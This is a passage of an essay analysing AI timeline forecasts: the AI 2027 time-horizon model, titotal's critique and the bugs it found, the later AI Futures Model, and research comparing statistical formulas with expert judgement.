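Lifland and Jurkovic preferred their other method, in which the shape of the curve matters less. It starts from the point when AI matches the best human scores on RE-Bench, METR's set of machine-learning engineering tasks, and extends the time horizon only to about 100 hours. It then adds time for skills the benchmark omits, such as handling large codebases and working without feedback. By titotal's count of Lifland's central estimates, the time horizon accounts for about 18 months of progress and the other skills for about 24.

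This method involves fewer doublings, so its forecast depends less on whether they get shorter. Oddly, though, its central estimate for the doubling time falls from 4.5 months to about three by the time AI reaches the top RE-Bench scores, even in the runs where the doubling time is supposed to be constant. The forecast also depends heavily on the research speed-up, without which Lifland's median date was four years later.

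### Different curves through the same data

The METR results available at the time did not settle the shape of the curve. titotal fitted two curves, each with three adjustable parameters, to the 11 data points, and both fitted about equally well. One was the AI 2027 type of superexponential, in which each doubling takes 8.4% less time than the last. The other also speeds up, but more gently, and never reaches infinity. By 2030, the time horizon is infinite on the first curve and a few months on the second.

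The model's own two main shapes also take a long time to separate. Starting from 15 minutes, and before any research speed-up, they give:

| Time since the start | Constant doubling time | Each doubling 10% shorter |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 1.6 hours | 1.9 hours |
| 2 years | 10 hours | 38 hours |
| 3 years | 64 hours | About 5 work-years |

Claude Opus 4.6 came out a year after Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and METR's fit gives it an 80% horizon of about 1.2 hours. That is somewhat below both curves, but METR had changed its task suite in the meantime, and the 95% interval for the same model's 50% horizon spans a factor of 12. Such an uncertain measurement cannot distinguish between the curves' values of 1.6 and 1.9 hours. The curves won't diverge enough for METR's tests to tell them apart until a large part of the forecast period has passed.

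To illustrate how much freedom this leaves, titotal drew six curves that someone could defend with a plausible story about which data to trust:

| Curve | Reaches Jurkovic's threshold | Reaches Lifland's threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Each doubling 20% shorter | Mid-2026 | Mid-2026 |
| AI 2027 superexponential with research speed-up | Mid-2026 | End of 2026 |
| Exponential at the pace of 2024–25 | Mid-2027 | Mid-2029 |
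| The gentler of the two fitted curves | Mid-2029 | Mid-2031 |
| Exponential at the pace of 2019–25 | 2031 | 2035 |
| Growth that levels off at 10 hours | Never | Never |

titotal endorsed none of these curves and did not consider them equally likely. The authors liked this part of the critique, and AI Futures Project agreed that different lines through the data lead to different conclusions. The two fastest curves have since failed. They required an 80% horizon of at least 250 hours by mid-2026, about 200 times what METR had measured for Opus 4.6 that February.

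The critique also found that a curve on the AI 2027 website was not an output of the forecasting model. The website showed a smooth superexponential curve through METR's data, and members of the group later plotted new AI models against it as weak evidence for their forecast. The caption described doublings that became 15% easier each time, rather than the forecasting model's 10%. Lifland compared the curve with simulated runs that reached a superhuman coder in March 2027, the date in the scenario, and agreed that it did not represent them. New data points that landed on the curve therefore did little to show whether the forecasting model was right.

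### Running the speed-up backwards

The formula for how much AI speeds up research also applies to past years. When titotal ran it backwards, it implied that AI progress was 66% faster in 2025 than in 2022. Jurkovic himself estimated that AI tools had made algorithmic progress only 3% to 30% faster.

The cause was a bug. The extra speed from AI was supposed to grow exponentially, from 0.1 to 7.5 in Lifland's case, but the code made the whole multiplier grow exponentially, from 1.1 to 8.5. At the halfway point, the code gave a multiplier of 3.06 instead of the intended 1.87.

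The multiplier was meant to fall towards 1 for earlier years, representing research without AI, but in the code it falls towards zero. This implies that early AI tools slowed researchers down. The multiplier looked right at the start and end of the forecast period, so the error was easy to miss until someone looked at the years outside it.

By the formula above, correcting the bug adds about five months to Lifland's superexponential path and ten to his exponential one. The authors estimated that it moved the model's median by about nine months. According to AI Futures Project, the correction also makes the superexponential curve fit past time horizons much better and the exponential one fit them worse. The group called the better fit lucky, because it had not checked the model's projections for past dates before publishing it.

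The authors paid titotal $500 for the corrections. They also withdrew one of their arguments for superexponential growth, that developers had been releasing models sooner after training them. If GPT-4 was released seven months after training and later models only one month after, release dates make progress look faster than it was. Correcting for this lowers the recent growth rate, which weakens the case for superexponential growth.

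### The theoretical case for a superexponential curve

The authors kept their main assumption, superexponential growth, and by December 2025 they thought they should have given it more than a 45% chance. Their reasons depend more on theory than on METR's data.

The AI 2027 forecasters' main argument for faster-than-exponential growth starts from the definition of a time horizon. If an AI system can complete at least 80% of coding tasks of every length that people can manage, its 80% horizon is infinite. An exponential curve never reaches infinity, so if developers can build such a system with a finite amount of effective compute, growth must eventually become faster than exponential. METR made the same point in its original paper.

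titotal found the idea of an infinite horizon unreasonable, because even a system that could do thousand-year tasks would already be extremely powerful. The authors had raised a different doubt themselves in their original write-up: a system's success rate could keep falling as tasks get longer, which would leave its horizon finite even if it outperformed people. AI Futures Project still considers that possible but unlikely, because a much faster system can try again. Suppose a person has only a 2% chance of completing some enormous task, and an AI system of equal skill can make 100 independent attempts in the same time. If it can recognise a success, it completes the task 87% of the time. The result relies on those conditions, and attempts by the same system may well fail for the same reason.

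A physicist who commented on AI Futures Project's blog questioned whether the time horizon needs to be infinite. To surpass any human coder, a system needs only a horizon longer than anyone could work in a lifetime. A 40-year career is 80,000 hours, which is 18.3 doublings from 15 minutes. At a constant 4.5 months per doubling, that would take just under seven years.

Even if the argument from infinity is correct, it is little help in predicting the next few years. A curve that must eventually bend upwards might start bending at a time horizon of an hour, a month or a century. The authors acknowledge that growth could stay close to exponential until quite late, though they expect the change to be gradual and noticeable earlier.

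Their second argument is meant to fill that gap. Going from one-minute to two-minute tasks mostly takes specialised knowledge, while going from 1,000-year to 2,000-year tasks mostly takes skill at planning, dividing up work and noticing mistakes. Long tasks use those skills repeatedly, so improving them should help with many long tasks at once.

The opposite is also plausible. titotal pointed out that AI systems learn from examples and that there are far more tutorials for short tasks than for year-long ones. A reader commenting on the version of the group's reply posted on the forum LessWrong, *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines*, suspected that tasks of more than 12 or 48 hours might require kinds of planning that shorter ones never test.

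The authors' view now has some support on a narrow class of tasks. In 2026, Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* argued that superexponential growth was well under way, at 50% reliability, for software engineering (SWE) tasks whose results are easy to check. On these tasks, a system can keep noticing and fixing its mistakes, however long the job. The post adds that on many other tasks, AI systems make poor judgements and have trouble recognising them. Those other tasks would hold back automated research, so this evidence supports the mechanism more than a date.

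None of these arguments yields a shortening rate of 10%. Lifland later tried to estimate the rate from his own experience of coding, without first working out what his answers would imply for the model. When he compared the step from one hour to four hours with the step from one week to four weeks, he got doublings that shorten by about 7% each time. Comparing the one-week-to-four-weeks step with the step from one year to four years gave about 30%. Going from 15 minutes to 10 work-years would take 45 months if the rate were 7% throughout, and 15 months if it were 30%. He concluded that the curve probably bends too much at short horizons and too little at long ones, but he found no better curve that was similarly simple.

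### The revisions of 2025

Lifland had already revised the simpler method in May 2025, after suggestions from another critic, Peter Johnson. The changes moved its median from August 2027 to February 2029. The largest change, a better treatment of diminishing returns to research, added 13 months. These medians come from the full simulation, which mixes the three shapes, so they differ from the single-path dates given earlier.

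Another change, to when superexponential growth begins, shifted the forecast by five months. In the revised version, a quarter of runs are superexponential from the start, and most of the others become so at some longer horizon. titotal saw no reason for this delay. Lifland replied that the case for superexponential growth is much stronger at long horizons. This is consistent with his theoretical argument, but it means that METR's existing data cannot test the assumption.

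Lifland also gave the shortening rate a range instead of fixing it at 10%, which moved the median by only one month. This understates how much the rate matters, because slower and faster rates partly cancel out in the median, and the rate has no effect in runs that never become superexponential. In a run that is superexponential from the start, lowering the rate from 15% to 5% adds nearly two years of progress to the wait.

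With the speed-up bug fixed as well, the median reached November 2029. The chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to about 30%. The authors regard that as a substantial correction but still consider 2027 a serious possibility.

### A new model and a five-year shift

In December 2025, AI Futures replaced both methods with the AI Futures Model. It still extends METR's time horizons to a threshold, but it ties their growth to effective compute and calculates how fast effective compute will grow. In the model, human and AI coders run experiments, which also use computing power. The value of each experiment depends on research taste, meaning skill at choosing what to investigate and learning from the results. The experiments lead to better software, which combines with more training compute to produce more capable AI. That AI codes faster and has better research taste,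 and the cycle repeats.

The new model also replaced the assumed shape of progress after coding is automated. In the AI 2027 model, each doubling of AI's research speed-up took about 0.7 times as long as the one before, even if the company's compute never grew. In the new model's median case, each doubling takes 20% longer than the one before if only research taste improves, and doublings get shorter in only 38% of runs. Progress can still accelerate in the median case, but only with growing compute and better coding.

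With every parameter at its median, the forecast date for a superhuman coder moved from January 2027 in the old model to December 2031 in the new one. AI Futures attributes about two of these five years to diminishing returns and weaker help from AI before the milestone, and about one year each to new parameter estimates, slower growth in compute and staff, and the compute needed for experiments.

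The old model overestimated how much AI would help partway through the forecast. About half of the excess came from the bug, and the rest came from an optimistic method of interpolating between the present and the milestone.

Only 0.6 years of the shift comes from new evidence about AI systems, whose 80% horizons had grown more slowly than the old parameters predicted. At least three years come from adding or correcting parts of the model. The model's authors say that these improvements changed their views more than the new evidence did. A forecaster who only entered eight months of new METR results into the old model would have missed most of the correction.

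The old model's simulation gave an 80% range from October 2025 to 2039, and the new date falls well within it. The range was wide because the parameters and the curve were uncertain, but it did not allow for the mistakes that later moved the forecast. The shift is five years between the two superexponential versions, but three and a quarter years if measured from the old model's exponential date of September 2028.

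### The choice of curve in the new model

The new model is more sophisticated, but the shape of the time-horizon curve still strongly affects its forecast. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of its authors, prefers a superexponential curve. When he switched to an exponential curve and kept his other parameters, the forecast arrival of the Automated Coder moved back five years, to 2034. When he also shortened the doubling time to about four months, to match the recent trend, the forecast moved up to 2030.

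In Kokotajlo's version, the choice of curve therefore changes the forecast date as much as all the corrections between the two models. A faster exponential can undo most of the difference, so a modeller who gets the shape wrong may still get roughly the right date if an error in the doubling time offsets it. Kokotajlo also doubted that he should have kept the other parameters fixed, because someone who expects exponential growth may interpret a time horizon differently and might then choose a different threshold.

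The recent speed-up in METR's trend could mean that superexponential growth has begun, but he was inclined to doubt it. Progress on other benchmarks sped up at the same time, including some where nobody expects superexponential growth. Developers had also begun to spend much more on reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and learns from its successes, and they cannot keep increasing that spending at the same pace. He expected the growth rate to fall back towards its long-run average.

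### A fixed pattern in Davidson's model

Davidson's Full Takeoff Model contains a less visible assumption of the same kind. The user enters the compute needed to automate all cognitive tasks and the gap between that figure and the compute needed to automate 20% of them. The code then sets the other thresholds in a fixed pattern. It divides the gap, in orders of magnitude, into seven equal steps and places 50% automation four steps below full automation, 20% seven steps below, 10% eight and a half, and 5% nine and a half.

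Suppose a modeller decides that the hardest tasks need a thousand times more compute than Davidson assumed, but has not changed her mind about the easiest fifth. She raises the requirement for full automation from 10³⁶ to 10³⁹ FLOP and widens the gap from four orders of magnitude to seven:

| Tasks automated | Compute needed before (FLOP) | Compute needed after (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 10³⁶ | 10³⁹ |
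| 50% | 5 × 10³³ | 10³⁵ |
| 20% | 10³² | 10³² |
| 10% | 1.4 × 10³¹ | 3 × 10³⁰ |
| 5% | 4 × 10³⁰ | 3 × 10²⁹ |

The steps have become longer, so the easiest tasks now need about a twelfth as much compute as before. In the model, investors start putting much more money into AI once it can automate 6% of tasks. The modeller wanted only to make the last tasks harder, but the change also makes this investment boom start about two and a half years earlier.

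One critic rewrote this part of the code so that tasks below the 20% level always need the same fractions of the 20% requirement. In the rewritten code, the same change leaves the early milestones where they were, and the transition from 20% to full automation takes 11 years instead of 8.6. Davidson links the two ends of the range because tasks tightly bunched above 20% are probably bunched below it too.

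But the pattern also fixes how strong the link is. It makes the whole range below 20% half as wide as the gap above it, whereas Davidson himself expects the distance from 1% to 20% to be at least roughly as large as that from 20% to 100%. A Monte Carlo simulation that varies the requirement and the gap cannot correct for this, because every run uses the same pattern.

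## The judgement inside a model, and what is gained by writing it down

Davidson had no data to determine how to space the automation thresholds in his takeoff model, so he chose a pattern that seemed reasonable to him. Every explicit timeline model contains choices of this kind. The modeller has to choose a structure, set the parameters that data can't determine, decide how much weight to give each rival model, and adjust the output for whatever the model leaves out.

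### Choosing the structure

A modeller first has to decide which trend to extend. Kokotajlo would have preferred coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up programmers' work. If researchers had measured it every six months for the past few years, he could project when every engineer would work ten times as fast. Nobody has such a series, so the AI Futures Model extends METR's time horizons instead and relies on a guess about which horizon corresponds to an Automated Coder. In AI Futures' December 2025 post, Kokotajlo called the METR trend the best single source of evidence available but was nervous about relying on it so heavily.

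The modeller also has to decide how many factors to include. titotal counted six parameters in even a simplified version of AI 2027's time-horizon method and about nine in the full version. The forecasters' preferred method adds roughly five more. METR had 11 data points at the time, and titotal argued that extra parameters make a model worse when there is so little data. Despite all these parameters, the AI 2027 model left out regulation, economic growth and the supply of talented researchers.

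The AI Futures Project agreed that simpler models are better, other things being equal. But if its forecasters had left the extra factors out of the model, they would have adjusted for many of them in their heads afterwards, where readers could not see the reasoning. This is a good argument for writing a factor down, though doing so doesn't make its value any more certain.

### A date the forecasters set themselves

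The clearest example of a parameter set by judgement comes from AI 2027's second method, which starts from the date when AI matches the best human score on METR's RE-Bench tasks. Lifland and Jurkovic put that score at 1.5. They plotted past AI scores with a logistic curve, which rises steeply and then levels off at an upper limit.

Data from the early part of such a rise give very little indication of where the limit is. When titotal fitted the limit to the data, the curve levelled off near the scores AI had already reached, so it never got to 1.5. Lifland and Jurkovic had instead chosen the limit themselves. They centred it on 2.0, a third above the best human score, and reported that changing it by 0.25 moved the date by about half a year.

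titotal objected that this test covered only limits well above 1.5. On a logistic curve, the time from the midpoint of the rise to a score of 1.5 is proportional to ln(1.5 ÷ (limit − 1.5)). If the rest of the curve stays the same, that quantity is 1.1 for a limit of 2.0, 1.8 for a limit of 1.75, and 5.0 for a limit of 1.51. With a limit of 1.5 or less, AI never matches the best human score.

The simulation did not use the fitted curve at all. Each forecaster entered his own range of dates:

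| Source | 80% range for AI matching the best human score |
|---|---|
| Fitted curve | Early 2026 to early 2027 |
| Jurkovic | August 2025 to November 2026 |
| Lifland | September 2025 to January 2031 |

titotal found nothing in the code that drew on RE-Bench scores and accused the forecasters of presenting a tiny part of their reasoning as a major part of the simulation. The critique originally also said that the write-up left out the forecasters' own dates. titotal withdrew that claim after learning that a table listed them, but still thought readers would assume that the curve supplied the dates.

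Lifland defended the use of judgement, arguing that a forecaster should depart from a fitted trend when there is reason to think it wrong. He thought this one showed too little uncertainty. According to the write-up, the curve also probably rose slightly too fast, because the first quarter of 2025 had passed without a new top score. Lifland agreed that the text had been unclear and added a sentence explaining that the curve had informed the dates but was not their only source. The AI Futures Project also conceded that the RE-Bench step had little point, blamed a shortage of time, and dropped it from the next model.

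Lifland's case for a wider range is convincing, because the curve's range of about one year depended on a guessed limit. His own range of more than five years better reflected what anyone knew. The write-up's other reason, that the curve rises too fast, is harder to reconcile with the numbers. It implies later dates, yet Jurkovic's range was earlier than the curve's, and by titotal's reading both forecasters' single most likely dates were about half a year earlier than the curve's.

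### Weighting rival models

With Lifland's parameters, the time-horizon method gave a median of August 2027 for the superhuman coder, and the RE-Bench method gave December 2028. Forecasters from FutureSearch, who also contributed to the project, arrived at 2032. Lifland and Jurkovic preferred the RE-Bench method, but titotal considered it in many ways the worse of the two because it added complications without justifying them. No superhuman coder exists yet, so the methods cannot be checked against the actual date, and the weights given to them rest on judgement, as Cotra's weights for her biological anchors did.

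Suppose one model gives a 60% chance of a milestone by 2030 and another gives 20%. A forecaster who puts three-quarters of the weight on the first model gets 50%, and one who puts three-quarters on the second gets 30%. Two forecasters can therefore accept every number in both models and still disagree by 20 percentage points.

One commenter on titotal's critique suggested using a much wider set of models, including some in which progress stalls, and giving the AI 2027 model very little weight. This would avoid relying on a single curve. But someone still has to choose which models to include, and including three variants of the same idea counts that idea three times.

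### Adjusting the output

Lifland and Kokotajlo both published the adjustments they made to the AI Futures Model's output in December 2025. Lifland's forecasts for the Automated Coder, and for the time from there to superintelligence (AI much better than the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks), changed as follows:

| Forecast | Model with Lifland's parameters | Lifland's all-things-considered view |
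|---|---|---|
| Automated Coder, median | Late 2030 | Mid-2032 |
| Automated Coder, 90th percentile | 2062 | 2085 |
| Superintelligence within one year of the Automated Coder | 26% | 30% |
| Superintelligence within three years of the Automated Coder | 43% | 60% |

He moved the median later mainly to allow for undiscovered mistakes and for shortages of training data, which the model leaves out. He made the later stage faster because the model also omits the automation of chip design, chip production and the wider economy. He thought that allowing for undiscovered mistakes would, on balance, slow this stage too, but that the omitted automation outweighed this.

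Lifland had made a similar adjustment to the AI 2027 model. The model forecast a superhuman coder in December 2028, but his own median was 2030, and by December 2025 he thought 2030 looked closer to the truth. The milestone had not arrived, so the evidence for this was a newer model's forecast, which was December 2031 with median parameters. Compared with that forecast, his adjustment went in the right direction but not far enough. Studies of business forecasts are a better test of whether such adjustments help, because the outcomes are known.

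Kokotajlo's intuition conflicted with the model's forecast, and he mostly deferred to the model. He felt the Automated Coder could not be more than five years away, given how far AI had come in the previous five. He had some reason to trust that feeling, since he had relied almost entirely on intuition to write *What 2026 Looks Like*, an earlier forecast that he thought had held up well. Even so, he judged his intuition was probably wrong this time and moved his forecast later.

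He kept the model's median but widened the range in both directions. He estimated a 9% chance of "things going crazy" by the end of 2026 and a 6% chance that AGI would still not exist in 2050. He also had private information that pointed towards earlier dates. Readers can't check that information, but because he mentioned it, they know that his view rests partly on it.

### Allowing for a model that may be wrong

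Lifland chose the size of his adjustment by feel. Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg describe a more explicit correction in "Probing the Improbable", a paper about estimating the risk of unlikely disasters, such as an accident at a particle collider. A calculated probability is reliable only if the argument behind it is sound, so they separate the two possibilities:

P(X) = P(X | sound) × P(sound) + P(X | unsound) × P(unsound)

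Here X is the event, and the vertical bar means "given that the argument is". Suppose a model gives a 5% chance of transformative AI by a certain year. A forecaster thinks the model is 70% likely to be sound, and would put the chance at 30% if it is not. The corrected forecast is 0.05 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3, or 12.5%.

That is two and a half times the model's own answer, and nearly three-quarters of it comes from the second term. The model supplied only the 5%. The 70% and the 30% are judgements, and both have a large effect:

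| Change to the example | Corrected forecast |
|---|---|
| None | 12.5% |
| The model gives 10% instead of 5% | 16% |
| Trust in the model is 90% | 7.5% |
| Trust in the model is 50% | 17.5% |
| The forecast without the model is 10% | 6.5% |
| The forecast without the model is 50% | 18.5% |

Doubling the model's output changes the answer by 3.5 percentage points. Changing the trust placed in the model by 20 points changes the answer by 5 points, and changing the fallback forecast by 20 points changes it by 6 points.

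The correction matters most when a model's result is extreme. If a calculation puts the risk of a disaster at one in a billion, but there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that the calculation is flawed and a one-in-a-thousand chance of disaster if it is, the overall risk is about one in a million, almost all of it from the possibility of a flaw. The same caution applies to a timeline model that makes AI within a few years look nearly impossible.

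The formula simplifies by treating a model as either sound or unsound. The bug in the AI 2027 code moved the median by about nine months, so the original result was wrong but not worthless. The formula also has the forecaster estimate two things separately, which may not be possible in practice. Someone who formed their general view of AI timelines by reading models cannot easily say what they would believe if those models were wrong.

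Past errors give some idea of how much trust is reasonable. The Cotra, Davidson and AI 2027 models all needed corrections that moved their central dates by years, so 70% is generous if "sound" means getting the date roughly right. These corrections give less support to Lifland's view that unknown mistakes usually make a forecast too early. The AI 2027 model's date moved later, but Cotra's and Davidson's moved earlier.

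### Whether the conclusion comes first

Some critics suspect that modellers begin with a date and then look for parameters that produce it. Kokotajlo faced this charge after describing how he had changed each parameter in the spreadsheet for Cotra's model to the value he thought most accurate. He got a median of about 2030, compared with her 2050. A critic asked why modellers shouldn't admit that the intuition came first, if the same framework could produce either date.

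Kokotajlo replied that, as he remembered it, experimenting with the model had changed his intuitions rather than his intuitions changing the model, though he found it hard to be sure. He accepted that people in general have a strong tendency to fit models to their intuitions. He said that intuition plays a central role in his own work, and that a model helps him express, refine and sometimes change it. He promised to say so more prominently in future.

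Getting two dates from the same spreadsheet does not prove the charge. A framework with adjustable inputs should give different answers to people who disagree about the inputs, and later measurements of algorithmic progress moved Cotra's forecast towards his. But his memory of the order of events isn't strong evidence against the charge. Better evidence is that in December 2025 he moved his forecast later because of a model, against his intuition. Forecasters can also choose a parameter before knowing what date it implies, as Lifland did when he estimated how quickly doublings get shorter.

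The finished model behind AI 2027 was partly a check on a date the team already had in mind. By Kokotajlo's account, the team first set the scenario in 2027 because that was his median at the time, based on arguments about how AI training would improve and on a crude early version of the RE-Bench method. Later modelling and new evidence moved his median to 2028, but the team kept the date because he still considered 2027 the most likely year and rewriting the scenario would have taken a lot of work. He said the team would have rewritten it if the model had made 2027 look implausible.

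Another critic similarly suspected that social pressure had helped determine Cotra's date. The critic argued that if she had used a faster rate of algorithmic progress, she might have changed something else to keep the result respectable. Scott Alexander looked into this and came to doubt it, because she had very little data on algorithmic progress to choose from, and rounding the available estimate up instead of down would still have given a late date. The critic pointed out that Cotra shortened her timelines in 2022 mostly by changing other parts of her reasoning, so she had had other ways to reach an earlier date.

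The rate of algorithmic progress she assumed was too low. Researchers could establish this because she had written the rate down, even though outsiders can't determine what motivated her to choose it.

### What publishing a model makes possible

Two people who disagree about a date can use an explicit model to find where they disagree. Kokotajlo, for example, thought a forecast by Ted Sanders, a forecaster at OpenAI, was badly wrong. When he examined the details, he found that Sanders's median estimate of the compute needed to run transformative AI was eight to ten orders of magnitude above that for GPT-4. They could then discuss that number instead of arguing about AI in general.

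A published model also lets readers compare its forecasts with new data. The AI 2027 time-horizon method started from an 80% horizon of 15 minutes, and GPT-5 reached 26 minutes in August 2025, an increase of 0.79 doublings. The AI Futures Project calculated a doubling time of about seven months measured from the release of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and about four months measured from 1 April, the date it gives for the forecasting model's publication.

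Because the group showed its working, readers can find an error in the second figure. The calculation uses 3.2 months for the time between 1 April and GPT-5's release on 7 August, but the correct interval is 4.2 months. Correcting this gives a doubling time of about 5.3 months, slower than the 4.5 months at the centre of the forecast. One new AI system is weak evidence, but the error made the data look more favourable to the forecast than they were.

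Criticism can improve a model as well as correct the record. Zvi argues in *Analyzing A Critique Of The AI 2027 Timeline Forecasts* that the way to get detailed criticism is to publish a wrong answer at length and then fix it. The AI Futures Project had offered to pay for critiques, and it paid both titotal and Peter Johnson. Review before publication had been much less effective. The team sent its timelines write-up to the people who reviewed later drafts of the scenario, but believes almost none of them looked at it. Nobody raised titotal's objections.

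### How a model can mislead its readers

Technical detail helps experts find a model's mistakes, but it can also persuade other readers that there are none. Few readers check a model's code. By the group's own count, almost a million people visited the AI 2027 website in its first few weeks, and the main errors in the timelines model remained public for more than two months before titotal described them in detail. A casual reader, titotal argued, would see graphs, simulations and five research appendices and assume that the forecast followed from strong evidence.

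The AI Futures Project replied that it had never claimed the kind of certainty found in physics. The website's front page said only that trend extrapolations had "informed" the scenario, and compared the task to predicting how a third world war would go. But the timelines forecast had no equally explicit warning until the group added one saying that the forecast "relies substantially on intuitive judgment". The group also added a note to the website explaining that 2027 had been its most likely year and that its medians were somewhat later.

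Another critic did not object to publishing such models but wanted the most influential assumptions stated at the front, along with tests showing how the result changes without them. This seems better than a general warning that the forecast is uncertain, because it tells readers what the forecast depends on. If they know that the choice of curve moves the date by years, they can decide whether to believe the curve.

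False precision is harder to fix. titotal declined to offer an alternative model, arguing that turning vague beliefs about AI into yearly forecasts would only make people overconfident. According to the critique, the AI 2027 ranges looked wide but were still "severe underestimates" of the real uncertainty, and the AI Futures Project agreed to some extent. Leaving out the numbers would avoid the false precision but make the forecast harder to test, because a claim like "AI could arrive soon" is compatible with almost any outcome.

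### Acting on a flawed model

titotal objected most strongly to people basing life decisions on models like this one. The critique recommends plans that would work under extreme uncertainty about AI, and warns against actions that would "blow up in your face" if the forecast proved badly wrong.

The AI Futures Project agreed with this as a general rule, but argued that nobody can avoid relying on some forecast. Lifland's example was the decision to go to law school, which makes less sense if AGI is near, because the costs come early and the benefits arrive over a whole career. Someone who ignores AGI because it is speculative is in effect assuming that it is far away, while someone who avoids all expensive commitments because the future is uncertain is in effect assuming that AGI may be close.

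Extreme uncertainty about when AGI will arrive can also lead to very different forecasts. If it means that AGI is equally likely to arrive in each of the next thousand years, the chance that it arrives during a three-year law degree is 0.3%. If it means giving some weight to the short timelines of people who run AI companies, the chance might be 10%, the figure in Lifland's example. The second figure is about 33 times the first, and a student choosing a robust plan would still need to know which was closer to the truth.

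The same problem affects people who work on AI policy. One reply to titotal argued that the best steps if AGI is a few years away, such as entering government immediately, differ from the best steps if it is 30 years away, such as building up expertise. A compromise might be poor in both cases. The reply also pointed out that many choices people had made because of short timelines, such as saving less or delaying children for a few years, were moderate hedges, not ruinous bets.

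However, this does not mean that any model is better than none. A commenter who sided with titotal gave two examples from economics. Paul Samuelson repeatedly predicted that the Soviet economy would overtake the American one. Politicians in the 2010s used "Growth in a Time of Debt", a paper by Carmen Reinhart and Kenneth Rogoff, to justify austerity before other economists discovered that its spreadsheet left five of 20 countries out of an average. A flawed model does harm when people trust it more than the evidence warrants, perhaps because it looks technical. In the formula above, this means they set P(sound) too high.

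*AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, an essay by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor in AI as Normal Technology, makes a broader case against using such numbers in government. It describes the process as laundering speculation through "pseudo-quantification". Narayanan and Kapoor prefer policies that are compatible with a range of risk estimates and do some good even if the risk is negligible. One reader replied that if nobody can estimate the risk, nobody can be confident that restricting AI is unnecessary.

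In *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment*, Hickman (2024) defends the use of probabilities for rare or unique events, including in policy. She works for the forecasting site Metaculus, which she disclosed in her reply. She summarizes Narayanan and Kapoor as objecting to forecasts of long-run, unique or rare events in any system that is not purely physical.

Their target is the probability that AI will cause a catastrophe such as human extinction, not the date when advanced AI will arrive. Part of the argument also applies to timeline forecasts, since the arrival of transformative AI would also be a unique event that depends on human choices. But a timeline model can make intermediate forecasts that people can check, such as the time horizon AI should reach within a year. An estimate of extinction risk offers far fewer such tests.

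## Formulas against judgement where the outcomes are known

Nobody can yet check a forecast date for transformative AI against the real one. In other fields, researchers have compared the accuracy of formulas and human judgement since the middle of the 20th century, on questions from psychiatric diagnosis to the price of solar panels. The formulas have usually been more accurate, though often by a small margin and under conditions that AI forecasts only partly meet.

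### Statistical and clinical prediction

The oldest comparison of formulas with judgement comes from psychology. *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures* (Grove and Meehl, 1996) distinguishes two ways of turning facts about a person into a prediction. In clinical prediction, someone thinks the facts over, perhaps with colleagues, and reaches a conclusion. In mechanical or statistical prediction, a fixed procedure such as an equation combines the facts, so the same facts always give the same answer.

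Paul Meehl's 1954 book "Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction" reviewed studies that had used both clinical judgement and statistical formulas to predict the same outcome, such as how professors would rate their graduate students. The formulas did better. In 1965, Meehl knew of only one study in which clinical judgement had done better, and another psychologist soon disputed it.

In 2000 William Grove and colleagues combined 136 studies from medicine and psychology that compared mechanical prediction with clinicians' judgement. Mechanical prediction was about 10% more accurate on average. Depending on the analysis, it was substantially better in 33% to 47% of the studies, while clinical judgement was substantially better in only 6% to 16%. In the rest, the two were about equally good. Mechanical prediction kept its advantage even when the clinicians were experienced, and clinicians did relatively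 worse when their information included an interview.

Kuncel (2013) concludes from the reviews in this field that whether people use an equation matters much more than which one they use. It also concludes that people collect information well but are poor at combining it into a decision.

Researchers could fit these equations to data on hundreds of earlier patients or students whose outcomes were known. Transformative AI has no earlier cases, so a modeller cannot fit an equation to its arrival this way.

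### Why crude weights can beat experts

*The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (Dawes, 1979) showed that a formula can do well even when nobody has fitted its weights to past outcomes. One of its examples was the admission of psychology students to the University of Oregon. Dawes wanted to use the students' admissions test scores, their undergraduate marks and the selectivity of their colleges to predict how the faculty would later rate them.

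He measured accuracy by correlation, which is 0 when predictions and outcomes are unrelated and 1 when they match perfectly. The admissions committee's ratings had a correlation of 0.19 with the later faculty ratings. An equation with weights fitted to past students scored 0.38. Putting the three measures on a common scale and simply adding them up scored 0.48. The committee's figure came from only 23 of the 111 students, so this example is weak by itself, but Dawes found the same pattern elsewhere:

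| What was predicted | Judges | Equation imitating the judges | Random weights | Equal weights | Fitted weights, tested on new cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neurosis or psychosis, by clinical psychologists | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.46 |
| First-year marks, by Illinois students | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| First-year marks, by Oregon students | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
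| Faculty ratings, by the Oregon committee | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.39 | 0.48 | 0.38 |

The equation imitating the judges used the weights that best reproduced their predictions, and it beat them because it applied those weights consistently. More surprisingly, equations with random weights did about as well as that one, provided Dawes had set the direction of each effect, for example that higher test scores should count in a student's favour.

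Dawes concluded that people are good at choosing what to look at but bad at combining what they find. In one study he cites, doctors examined tissue samples from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease, recorded specific features and then rated how severe each case was. The severity ratings were almost unrelated to how long the patients survived, but an equation using the features the doctors had recorded did predict survival.

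The exact weights matter little because different weightings tend to produce similar rankings. Suppose one formula counts a student's test score twice as heavily as her marks, and another counts her marks twice as heavily as her test score. Even if scores and marks are unrelated, the two formulas' predictions have a correlation of 0.80. The correlation is higher if scores and marks tend to rise together.

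This is encouraging for anyone who builds a timeline model from guessed parameters. Dawes recommended crude formulas even for outcomes that nobody could measure, as long as people had a good idea which factors mattered and in which direction. He answered the objection that judgement might do better over long periods by saying that the distant future is harder to predict by any method, and that nobody had given a reason why formulas should deteriorate faster than people do.

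However, a high correlation requires only the right ranking. If a formula put every student's mark exactly ten points too high, its correlation with the real marks would not change. A forecaster of transformative AI needs the date of a single event, with nothing to rank it against. The growth rate in a timeline model also matters more than the weights in Dawes's formulas, because halving it doubles the wait. His results support writing down the relevant factors and combining them consistently, but they don't show that the resulting date is accurate.

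### Experts against simple extrapolation

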